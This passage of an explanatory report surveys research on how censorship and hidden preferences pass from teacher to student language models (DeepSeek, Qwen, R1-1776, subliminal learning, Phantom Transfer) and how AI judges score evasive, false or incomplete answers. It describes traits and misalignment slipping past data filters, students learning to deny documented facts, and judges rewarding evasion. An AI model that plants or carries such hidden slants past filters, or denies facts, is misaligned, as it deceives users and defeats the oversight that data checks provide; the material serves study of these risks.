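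CTGT then compared the models on 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the famines of the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek scored 45.45 points lower on the Chinese subject than on its match. Every student stayed within 1 point of its base model, according to *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, a post on the forum Hacker News by CTGT's founder, under the username cgorlla.

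The table that Penligent reproduces differs slightly, giving a gap of 0.43 points for the base model and −1.39 for the student taught by DeepSeek, a change of 1.8 points. The student did not move towards its teacher on either set of figures. In one example reported by Semafor, DeepSeek responded to a question about Uyghur detention camps with the claim that there was no evidence they existed, while the student responded that evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

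Several readers on Hacker News found the result obvious. CTGT had checked its training prompts, examples and source problems and found no content sensitive in China. One reader compared the experiment to training a model on forestry and then looking for censorship. cgorlla replied that the team had expected the result, but that a debate full of vague claims needed data from a realistic task. Another critic objected that the title refers to distillation in general, while the experiment covers one narrow use of it.

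Both objections limit what the result means, but the test still has some value. Some traits can pass from teacher to student through data that never mention them, an effect known as subliminal learning. CTGT did not find this effect, but it tested under conditions that made transfer unlikely, with a few hundred training examples, short hints, and a teacher and student from different model families.

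Cyril Gorlla, CTGT's founder, told Semafor that financial firms, which are potential customers, worry about how a model with inherited censorship would describe risk in the Chinese property sector. The experiment also leaves this question open, because CTGT's training problems dealt with subjects like option pricing and discounted cash flow. If a bank had DeepSeek write analyses of Chinese property developers and trained a student on them, the training data would directly include the teacher's treatment of China.

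CTGT has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells distilled models to firms in regulated industries, and a reassuring result could make those firms less hesitant, although Semafor notes that CTGT's products do not use Chinese models. It also promotes a method that it says removes censorship from models, which an alarming result might have helped to sell. VentureBeat's *New method lets DeepSeek and other models answer sensitive questions* describes the method. The company published its prompts, scoring rules and code, so others can check the measurement. It said it would next try a Chinese teacher with a Chinese base model such as Qwen, where transfer seems more likely, but no result from that test appears to have been published.

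### A student that learned to deny facts

A third experiment, also from July 2026, is harder to reconcile with the others. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) used Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher because it often denies facts about subjects like Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. Qwen answered 20,000 general prompts of the kind used to fine-tune Olmo 3, an open American model. Conmy then trained Llama-3.2-3B on the answers, starting from a pretrained version that had not yet learned to act as an assistant. A classifier flagged only four of the examples as sensitive in China, and removing them did not stop the student from inheriting the denials.

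Conmy asked each model 90 questions on censored subjects, and an AI judge counted how many documented facts it denied:

| Model | Facts denied |
|---|---|
| Llama before training | about 1% |
| Llama trained on Qwen's general answers, flagged examples removed | about 35% |
| Llama trained on Qwen's general answers and its answers to 660 prompts about China | 48% |
| Llama trained on Qwen's general answers and an honest teacher's answers to the same 660 prompts | about 5% |
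| Qwen, the teacher | about 44% |

In the second row, the transfer ratio is 34/43, or about 0.8, although the data contains almost no visible examples of the behaviour. The starting figure may be too low, since an untrained Llama that has not learned to answer questions may deny few facts only because it gives few relevant answers. Conmy's honest comparison models denied around 5 percent, and starting from that figure still gives a ratio of nearly 0.8. In the third row, the student's rate is slightly higher than the teacher's, at 48 percent against 44, but Conmy treats the two as roughly equal.

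The last two students in the table had the same prompts and the same general training data. They differed only in who answered 660 questions, about 3 percent of the total, yet one student denied about half the facts and the other denied one in twenty. This agrees well with the Taiwan experiment. When the data contain direct examples of how to treat a subject, a small number of them largely determines what the student does.

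Conmy mentions early follow-up work suggesting that more general political content may explain the puzzling 35 percent. If so, the student did see relevant examples, and the classifier missed them because they weren't about China. For example, an answer about protests in another country might show how Qwen treats governments and their critics without containing anything the classifier would flag. Until that work is published, transfer through wholly unrelated text remains possible.

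It is easier to explain why CTGT's student didn't pick up its teacher's refusals and official lines. Conmy's student learned from 20,000 complete answers on all sorts of subjects, and had no habits as an assistant before that training. CTGT's student was already a finished assistant, 40 times as large, and its training corrected short stretches of reasoning about finance. Shared starting weights can't explain the difference, because the teacher and student came from different model families in both experiments.

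DeepSeek's own students learned from 40 times as many samples as Conmy's student did, yet they hardly ever censored their answers. Different measurements may explain part of this difference. Naseh and colleagues counted only refusals and set lines, while Conmy counted denied facts, however the student worded them. Casademunt and colleagues saw a lower rate of falsehoods in the 70-billion-parameter student, which suggests that it did not fully inherit R1's habits, but they give no figure for the rate and no comparison with the original Llama. Asking all six students and their base models Conmy's 90 questions would show whether the students picked up more of R1's habits than the refusal counts reveal.

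### Building on a censored model

Developers who use Chinese models often retrain the model itself instead of distilling it. The new model starts with the old one's weights, including whatever makes it censor, so it can inherit the censorship even if the new training data contains no censored examples.

Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, tested four models that Japanese companies had made by retraining Qwen for their own market. They asked 300 questions in Chinese from a test set for checking compliance with China's rules, and searched the replies for phrases that signal a refusal or a reservation. Such phrases appeared in 11.7 percent of the Japanese models' replies, compared with averages of 40.7 percent for 17 Chinese models and 5.8 percent for four Llama models.

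So retraining seems to have weakened the censorship without removing it. The comparison is rough, because the Chinese average includes models from four developers, not just the Qwen versions the Japanese companies started from. Searching for phrases also misses any answer that gives the official line without hedging. The retrained models still refused or hedged far more often than DeepSeek's distilled students did on the questions Naseh and colleagues asked. The two sets of questions differ, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if weights pass on censorship more reliably than outputs do.

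### Training the censorship out

The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove its censorship. It identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model to answer 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. When Naseh and colleagues tested the retrained model, R1-1776, on the 10,030 questions, it censored none of them.

R1-1776's answers may have become less accurate, however. The researchers compared its answers to 600 of the questions with those the original R1 gave once they had got it to respond. Two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, judged which answer was more factually accurate. The original R1's answer was chosen by o3 in 62.5 percent of cases and by GPT-4.1 in 58.17 percent, and R1-1776's in the rest. In one answer, R1-1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional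 democracy. GPT-4.1 marked both claims as false, noting that Qin had signed the charter but had not written it.

These percentages measure which answer the judges preferred, not how many errors either model made. Naseh and colleagues were also comparing Perplexity's approach with their own, and an ordinary user of R1 would have received a censored reply to every one of these questions. But the Qin example points to a risk in using such a model as a teacher, because a student could learn to answer political questions freely and pick up invented history at the same time.

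The retraining had not entirely removed the censorship, either. Rager and colleagues tested a smaller R1-1776 that Perplexity also released, with 70 billion parameters. At full precision, it answered questions on Chinese politics. When compressed to 8 bits per weight to save memory, it refused to discuss ten groups of politically sensitive topics that the full-precision version discussed, and it answered a question about Tiananmen Square with R1's usual refusal. Much as with the unlearned models that quickly recovered their lost skills, the retraining had suppressed the behaviour but left enough of it in the weights for a small change to bring it back.

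A Perplexity engineer confirmed to the researchers that the company had evaluated the full version during development but was running the compressed one in its public service. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025. A developer who used the service to write training data before the fix could have collected refusals from a model advertised as free of them, and the Taiwan experiment suggests that even ten refusals could affect a student.

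## Can a slant pass through data that never mention it?

A student model can pick up a simple preference from a teacher's data that never mention it, an effect called subliminal learning. This happens most reliably when the student and teacher start from the same model. If a developer tells a teacher to love owls and has it write only numbers, a student trained on those numbers will name the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before. A similar effect might explain the denials of Conmy's Llama student, although most experiments on subliminal learning concern favourite animals.

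### Owls in number sequences

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model, the teacher, a favourite animal or tree through a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation). Fine-tuning the preference into the teacher also worked. The teacher continued sequences of random numbers, and the researchers threw out any reply that contained anything but numbers. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining replies, without the system prompt, and asked it about its favourites.

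The students named the teacher's favourite over 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the version published in *Nature*. A teacher can name its favourite at most 100 percent of the time, so if the student started at 12 percent, the transfer ratio is at least (60 − 12)/(100 − 12), or about 0.55.

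Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher, which they had fine-tuned to give harmful answers in general. The student still became misaligned after they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Misalignment also passed through step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, even though the team kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless. Some other traits, including a tendency to seek wealth, did not pass. Some students of teachers that favored owls also came to favor other birds.

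The filter may have missed something. The researchers read many examples and asked language models to classify the data, but neither method reliably found the trait. Changing the student gave better evidence against this possibility. Numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. Traits also failed to pass between GPT-4.1, its mini version and its nano version, although all three split text into the same tokens. If the numbers had an ordinary meaning connected with owls, these other students should have picked it up.

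The preference sometimes passed between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The 2025 summary said the two base models must be the same, but the Nature version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, allows for such cases by saying they must be the same "or behaviourally matched". Either condition mostly rules out this route for DeepSeek's released students and CTGT's finance student, because they came from different model families than their teachers.

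### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teachers and students that share a starting point. Suppose a developer makes a teacher by training a model for one small step of gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces some loss (a measure of error). A copy of the original model, the student, then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, whatever the inputs. By the theorem, this step cannot increase the student's error on the task the teacher was trained on, and will nearly always reduce it. So if the teacher's step made the sentence "My favourite animal is the owl" more probable, imitating the teacher on numbers should make it more probable in the student too.

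A simplified version, for a model with a single number as its output, shows why. Let w₀ be the shared starting weights and L the loss used to make the teacher. Let d be the direction in which L falls fastest (minus its gradient) and e the small size of the teacher's step, so the teacher's weights are w₀ + e·d. For a given input, let g be the gradient of the output, a list of how much the output changes as each weight changes. The teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about e·(g·d), where g·d means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. To close that difference, gradient descent moves the student's weights by

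s = a · e · (g·d) · g

where a is a positive number that sets the size of the step. The part of this movement that goes in the teacher's direction is

s·d = a · e · (g·d)² ≥ 0

because a square cannot be negative. L changes by about −s·d, so it falls or stays the same.

If a model has two weights and the teacher's step raised only the first, then d = (1, 0). If g = (3, 4), then g·d = 3 and the student moves in the direction (9, 12). Most of the movement is in the second weight, which the teacher's step didn't change, but the first weight also rises. If g = (−3, 4), then g·d = −3 and the student moves in the direction (9, −12), so the first weight rises again. A student with different starting weights has different gradients, so the formula no longer contains a square and the guarantee no longer holds.

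The guarantee is weak even when the models match, because g·d can be zero or close to it. When the work was posted online, a reader raised this objection, arguing that nobody could have predicted the owl result from the theorem. A co-author agreed about the prediction but thought the theorem was still informative because it rules out half of the possible outcomes. The co-author had asked two strong language models, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, whether imitation could move the student further from its teacher on other inputs, and both wrongly answered that it could.

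The theorem also covers only a single training step, full output probabilities and unfiltered data, whereas the owl experiment trained the student for many steps on sampled, filtered text. Cloud and colleagues came closer to the theorem's conditions with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Their student learned to classify digits although it trained on no images of digits and none of the teacher's outputs for the digit classes.

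### From odd digits to a love of owls

The theorem doesn't explain how a few unusual numbers could make a language model favour an animal. Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that some words and numbers are entangled, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of an unrelated token such as "087". A teacher that favours owls would then write 087 slightly too often, and a student that learned to do the same would become more likely to say "owl". *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) notes that merely prompting a model with 087 can make it favour owls.

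Schrodi and colleagues then removed the entangled tokens from the training data, and the students still picked up the preference. They traced it to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different favourites would write different numbers. When they left these positions out of the training loss, most of the effect disappeared. This shows which parts of the data matter, though not what the student learns from them.

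In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this effect to a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activity, pushes its behaviour in one direction whatever the prompt. They found that a system prompt about loving cats acts on the teacher much like a steering vector. In learning to write the teacher's digits, the student acquires a similar vector, which also affects its answers about animals. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher but kept the system prompt, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Undoing the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of its new preference.

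This account helps predict which preferences will pass. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals on three models. In Qwen2.5, adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs never made the original model name the animal, and none of those preferences passed to a student. The account may also explain why the models must match, because the same preference has different side effects on digits in different models.

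The student may learn which subject its teacher has a preference about without learning whether the teacher likes or dislikes it. Amjith and colleagues trained some students on numbers from a teacher told to love cats and others on numbers from one told to hate them. When asked which animal they loved, the first group named a cat in 42 percent of answers and the second in 39 percent, compared with 8 percent for the original model. For other subjects, the teacher's attitude made a difference. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite colour 65 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students of a teacher that hated it. A developer who finds that a model keeps bringing up a country therefore cannot infer that its teacher praised that country.

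### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these students learned through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The addition is the product of two thin matrices, and their width, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can take.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that LoRA causes the effect. With 10,000 examples per student, a preference for cats passed best at rank 8, and a preference for eagles, owls or wolves passed best at rank 64. Transfer was weaker at higher and lower ranks. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, passed on no preference. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three different models.

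Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends heavily on the system prompt. They trained one student on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student named a wolf in 97.9 percent of its answers, compared with 0.9 percent under Qwen's default system prompt. Much of the effect was tied to the name in the prompt, since switching off the LoRA additions at that name alone removed most of it in other students. An auditor who tests a model under only one prompt could therefore miss a slant that users would see under another.

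The claim about LoRA has not held up well. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, point out that Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate at every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When Feng's team tuned the rate for each rank, the peak at middle ranks disappeared and the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student. These are best cases, since the team reported results at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference at each rank.

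Full fine-tuning did transfer the preference strongly once the researchers supplied 500,000 different examples. Repeating a set of 10,000 up to 40 times was much less effective for high-rank students. Feng and colleagues think a student with little data and many adjustable weights can memorise the examples one by one. They think that when more data or a more restrictive training method makes memorising harder, adopting the teacher's preference becomes the simplest way to fit the numbers. In line with this, penalties that keep a student close to its starting weights made the transfer stronger.

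So adjusting all the weights does not by itself make large-scale training safe. DeepSeek trained its released students on about 800,000 samples, more than Feng and colleagues needed. But all 500,000 of Feng and colleagues' examples came from one teacher with one system prompt, and their student had only 7 billion parameters. A developer who mixes data from many sources would dilute the signal, and nobody has shown how diluted it can be at that scale and still reach the student.

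Companies that distil models into closely related ones, as Reflection AI did with Beam, are probably the most exposed. But Reflection AI trained Beam by on-policy distillation, and Feng and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to such methods.

### Ordinary sentences

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used ordinary sentences instead of number sequences. They had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 sentences about subjects like microscopes and software updates, with a system prompt that told it to love a certain animal. A judge discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed words connected with the animal. The researchers then trained copies of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared them with copies trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no favourite animal.

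Of the five animals, only dolphins and eagles showed a strong effect, with preference for them rising by 19.1 and 11.1 percentage points respectively. Preference for elephants and wolves rose by between 2 and 3 points, and the result for owls was not statistically significant.

The team also had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins, including one that called them vicious bullies. Students trained on the faithful paraphrases still came to prefer dolphins, by 18.1 points. Paraphrases of the same insults by a neutral teacher had no significant effect, so reading about dolphins doesn't by itself explain the preference. A second judge found softened or reversed insults in less than half a percent of the accepted sentences, though no human checked the paraphrases systematically. If the result holds, a developer can't cancel a teacher's slant by giving the teacher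 material that argues the other way.

Social stereotypes can pass through prose and code too. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that student models from three families gave more stereotyped answers after training on filtered stories or code from a biased teacher. The effect was larger on average for stories.

A slant can come from the choice of examples as well as from their wording, so even text that no biased model wrote can pass one on. Aden-Ali and colleagues selected examples from existing sets of human preference data by how well they fitted a biased prompt. Feng and colleagues repeated this with a prompt about loving owls, and students trained on some of the selections acquired the preference.

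### Across model families

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed preferences between unrelated models. They prompted the teacher models, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to favour the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or Joseph Stalin while writing short answers to general instructions. The team then removed answers that matched any of about 100 telltale patterns, and any in which a language model detected even slight approval of the target.

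The teacher's preference passed to the student in nearly every pairing. In one set of tests with Gemma 3 as the teacher, Llama 3.1 named Reagan as its favourite in 74 percent of its answers, Qwen3 in 96 percent and Gemma 4 in only 6 percent. Students of a teacher without the prompt never named him. Students often picked up a preference close to the teacher's instead of the same one. For example, students of a teacher that favoured Catholicism chose other branches of Christianity.

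GPT-4.1 couldn't produce an effective set of answers in favour of Stalin. Draganov and colleagues suggest that the model's training may have stopped it from adopting a pro-Stalin persona.

The Phantom Transfer answers probably still contain faint clues in their meaning or vocabulary, so these results don't show that number sequences can carry a preference between unrelated models. One pro-British answer that the filter caught listed "bin liners" among things people forget for a party. A filter that removes a clue like this one may well leave hundreds of weaker clues to the same preference, each too slight to notice. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work by Conmy and by Casademunt and colleagues that reaches this conclusion, and report that people and language models can often identify the preference by reading the data.

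Draganov and colleagues also tried using a steering vector in place of the teacher's prompt. The steering vector worked much less well, even though they left openly favourable answers in the data. This is another reason to think Phantom Transfer and the number experiments work differently.

Conmy's student came from a different model family than its teacher, so the kind of signal found in number sequences probably can't explain its denials. Faint political clues in the teacher's general answers are the more likely cause.

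### How much passes

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured transfer at several strengths of the teacher's trait. They weakened the refusals of two models to different degrees and had them answer about 1,000 harmless prompts. They then trained copies of the original models on those answers and tested all the models on 100 harmful requests. Their transfer ratio compares each student with a control student trained on the unaltered model's answers, so it excludes any loss of refusals from fine-tuning alone.

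| Model | Teacher complied | Student complied | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| Llama 2 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Llama 2 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

The Llama student kept refusing until its teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, while the Qwen student began following its teacher much earlier. The highest ratio is 0.61 when measured from the control student and would be 0.64 if measured from the untrained model. None of these students exceeded its teacher, so the experiment shows no amplification, but it covers only one round of distillation.

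The ratios are uncertain for three reasons. At the strongest setting, 19 percent of the Llama teacher's outputs in the safety test were repetitive or broken. The researchers also didn't test whether randomly disturbing the teacher would weaken a student's refusals as much. If it did, that would mean the students were reacting to damaged text in general. Finally, each figure is based on only 100 requests, judged by a single AI model.

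Harmless training data from a permissive teacher can weaken a student's refusals. This matters to a developer who relies on withheld knowledge, because the student ends up with a smaller gap than it started with.

### Defences applied to the data

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways of cleaning the Phantom Transfer data before training. Some looked for unusual words or for answers that stood out statistically. In the most generous tests, they told a judge exactly which preference to look for and how it had got into the data, or trained a classifier on examples of the slanted answers themselves. They also had another model paraphrase every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after training on data from Gemma 3, with random removal of a tenth of the examples for comparison:

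| Target | Random removal | Informed judge | Trained classifier | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 34% | 32% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 56% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 0% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 36% | 52% |

The informed judge flagged at most 6 percent of the slanted examples for any target. It had caught every example in two earlier kinds of attack, so the failure isn't due to a general inability to filter.

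Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from the judge and from paraphrasing as marginal, which seems to understate the effect of paraphrasing. It cut the rate by half or more for three of the four targets in this student. It had less effect on the full GPT-4.1, where the rate fell from 64 to 44 percent for Catholicism and from 80 to 60 percent for Reagan. Each figure comes from only about 50 questions, so differences of around ten points could be chance. Paraphrasing still left a clear preference in most cases, and a developer who didn't know the target would have no easy way to check for it.

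The effect of paraphrasing also depends on which model does it. In the experiment by Gisler and colleagues, the preference got into the data through the biased model's paraphrasing. Paraphrasing by an unrelated model would probably remove patterns specific to the teacher, but a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning, including any faint clues in it.

Of the defences, masking divergence tokens worked best on number sequences. But to find these tokens, a developer has to know where teachers with other preferences would have written something different, which requires access to the teacher and some idea of what to look for. Gisler and colleagues note that nobody had tested whether these tokens explain transfer through paraphrases. Cho and colleagues screened their stories and code with a score based on how a biased prompt changes the probability of each answer, which detected some of the contamination.

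Choosing a teacher from another model family prevents most of the transfer seen with numbers, but Phantom Transfer shows that it doesn't reliably prevent transfer through prose.

### Could a silence pass the same way?

Nearly all the traits in these experiments are preferences or behaviours, such as naming an animal, praising a politician or complying with a harmful request. For a deliberate knowledge gap to pass to a student model, the student would have to stop saying something, or stop knowing it.

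Refusal looks like a trait that could pass from teacher to student. Blank and colleagues found that the traits that pass are those that work like a single added vector. Earlier research, on which Konig and colleagues built their experiment, found that one direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses. A teacher told to refuse very often might therefore make its student somewhat more likely to refuse in general.

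Silence on one subject is harder to pass on, because the student would also have to learn when to refuse. But Draganov and colleagues passed on a preference for Catholicism that students showed mainly when a prompt mentioned Reagan, so a trait tied to one subject can pass to a student, at least when the training data is prose.

Missing knowledge is less likely to pass. The theorem applies to a teacher made by a small unlearning step, since unlearning is also training to reduce a loss. If a student started from the same weights and imitated this teacher on unrelated text, it would move slightly towards forgetting, or at least not away from it. The theorem gives no such guarantee for an ordinary pretrained student whose teacher learned from filtered data, because the two don't start from the same weights. Even when Lee and colleagues trained a student directly on an ignorant teacher's predictions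 about Korean, the student kept enough of the language to relearn it quickly, so training on unrelated text would presumably remove less.

Subliminal learning can pass on abilities as well as tastes, however. Amjith and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which students picked up a teacher's ability to predict the outputs of a small random network. One of the researchers behind the owl experiment doubted that an arbitrarily long password or number sequence would pass. To test for gaps directly, researchers could have a teacher that refuses to discuss one harmless subject write number sequences, train a copy of its original model on them, and count the student's refusals on that subject. A relearning test on the same student could show whether it had also lost any knowledge of the subject.

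## What does an AI judge do with an answer it cannot check?

A judge usually scores even the answers it cannot check. It may base the score on its own beliefs, a reference answer from the developer, or the answer's style and format. A knowledge gap can enter training through any of these. What the policy learns depends on how the judge ranks true answers against evasive and false ones.

### True, evasive and false answers

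Suppose that a policy, when asked about a suppressed protest, answers truthfully 60 percent of the time, evasively 20 percent and falsely 20 percent. The table applies the formula for ideal training, with b = 1, to three judges. Each gives one extra point of reward to the kind of answer it favours, if any:

| Judge | True | Evasive | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no preference | 60% | 20% | 20% |
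| Prefers evasive answers | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| Marks true answers wrong and false ones right | 45% | 15% | 40% |

A judge with no preference between true and evasive answers leaves the policy as it was, whether it mostly gave true answers or mostly evaded. A judge that lacks knowledge of the subject may often behave like this. But few judges are indifferent to everything about an answer, so training may still favour whichever kind is longer or better formatted.

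An AI judge that favors evasive answers trains the other model to withhold information it has. A judge seems most likely to favor them when its developer trained it to deflect questions on the subject. Human judges' ratings made Anthropic's early assistant evasive in the same way.

A judge that marks the true answer wrong does the most harm if it also accepts a false one, because the policy then learns to give the false answer. The filtered model that blamed botulism on bullying and social media would be a bad judge of answers about botulism. If a judge rejects every answer to a question, all the answers earn the same reward and the policy learns nothing from that question. If it rejects every answer but gives partial credit for "I don't know", the policy learns to say that.

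In all three cases the policy probably keeps its knowledge, because a low reward makes an answer less frequent without removing the facts behind it. A judge that lacks certain knowledge could therefore produce a policy that has that knowledge but rarely includes it in its answers.

### Judging with a reference answer

Developers often give a judge a reference answer so that it doesn't need to know the subject. *No Free Labels* tested how much this helps, using 1,200 model responses that people had labelled. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. They agreed with people far more often when they had a good reference written by a person.

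A reference answer may also make a judge stricter about vague answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers. In 10.8 percent of cases it rejected an answer that human raters accepted, and in only 0.9 percent it accepted one that they rejected. Some of the answers it wrongly rejected were true but lacked detail. So an evasive answer may score badly against a sound reference, even if the judge has no knowledge of the subject.

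But judges don't always follow the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges on four sets of questions. For each question they prepared a correct reference and a false one, and an answer to match each. The judge had to decide whether an answer was correct according to the reference, so it should have accepted a false answer when the reference contained the same falsehood. These are results for science questions, with the false references drawn at random from other answers of the same type:

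| Judge | Accuracy with correct reference | Accuracy with false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half of the answers matched the reference, so guessing would score 50 percent. The judges did worst when the reference and the answer were both false, often rejecting answers that agreed with the reference. Their accuracy fell more when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop in accuracy on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

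Lee, Hwang and colleagues conclude that more capable judges have the same problem, but in their own results GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any set of questions. The failure may be much smaller in current judges.

In most of these tests, the judge's belief was true and the reference was false, but a judge with a knowledge gap may face the reverse. In one part of the experiment that covers this case, the researchers took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the correct reference, then had it grade using each answer as the reference. Its accuracy was nearly the same either way. This suggests that a judge that is simply mistaken will defer to a correct reference, although a judge trained to defend an official line might not.

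### References with gaps of their own

A dataset's list of reference answers may omit a correct answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) examined 26 answers that were wrong according to a dataset's references but that human annotators found factually correct. Judges that had only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges that also had facts retrieved for the question gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

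Of 624 answers, a judge with only the references wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted 5. Some judges were also allowed to reply that they could not judge an answer, and 79 to 89 percent of the answers that received this reply were correct. A developer who discards unscored answers would therefore lose mostly correct ones.

An incomplete reference can also make judges too lenient. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, used technical standards for the internet, whose publisher records which documents have replaced older ones. Four judges had to catch answers that cited a replaced document. They always saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old document and the new one, and in some tests they also saw a line from the record. The researchers deleted 24 of 48 replacements from the record, so that it listed those old documents as still in force. The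 table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each judge caught:

| Judge | Documents only | With incomplete record | With incomplete record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. In 75 of the 77 misses, the judge raised no objection. The researchers also tried a line that read "no replacement recorded", which was true, but no judge returned to its earlier level.

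Three judges regained most of their catches when warned that the record was incomplete. But they also again flagged valid documents about as often as they had without the record, so they seem to have ignored it instead of weighing it against the documents. When Shah and colleagues added an option to report a conflict between the record and a document, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 citations and the other judges for at most 3. Before that, Gemini may often have detected the conflict but had no suitable way to report it.

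These judges followed a faulty record, while many of those that Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested overrode a faulty reference. The difference may come from the strength of a judge's prior beliefs. Models have learned a lot about famous people and school science, but probably much less about which networking standard replaced another. A judge whose developer filtered out a subject would also have weak beliefs about it, so it would probably rely on the reference and miss whatever the reference omits. A developer could therefore create a gap by removing a subject from the reference material, without changing the judge.

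### Noticing what an answer leaves out

An answer can be accurate in every sentence and still omit an important event. To penalise it, the judge has to notice the omission. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked for the missing lines. The best model averaged 71.2 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed lines and lines wrongly reported as missing.

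Three of the models also looked for added lines. In poems, they found nearly all of them, but they scored 56.9 percent lower on average when looking for missing lines. Marking each removal with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7 percent. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention mechanism, which lets it draw on earlier parts of a text, has nothing to attend to where text is absent.

These scores are out of date, and a short program can find lines missing from a copy. Wizwand's leaderboard *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)* lists a 2026 result of 81.1 for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a set-up that used code. The model scored almost perfectly on poems and number sequences, but only 44.7 on changes to software.

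A judge rarely has a complete answer to compare against. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder case with medical notes. The judge read a consultation transcript and a note about it. The researchers had removed a fact from 293 notes and added or altered one in 202 others.

They tried eight judge designs and measured how often each scored the flawed note below its correct version, counting ties as half. The rates were 79 to 94 percent for added or altered facts and 50 to 63 percent for omissions, where guessing would give 50. The judges thus barely favored complete notes over incomplete ones, and would give a policy little reward for including the missing fact.

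Neither telling the judge to check for completeness nor asking it eight times made it usable on single notes. Having the judge list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note worked better. One version of this method caught 36.9 percent of omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of complete notes. The eight original designs ran with the model's reasoning switched off, so their results may understate what a judge can do with more computation. Even a thorough judge can only look for facts it has, so an event missing from both the judge and its source material won't be on the list.

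Results on news are similar. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that general-purpose open models that process text and images often missed misleading omissions in news previews. Reasoning models caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

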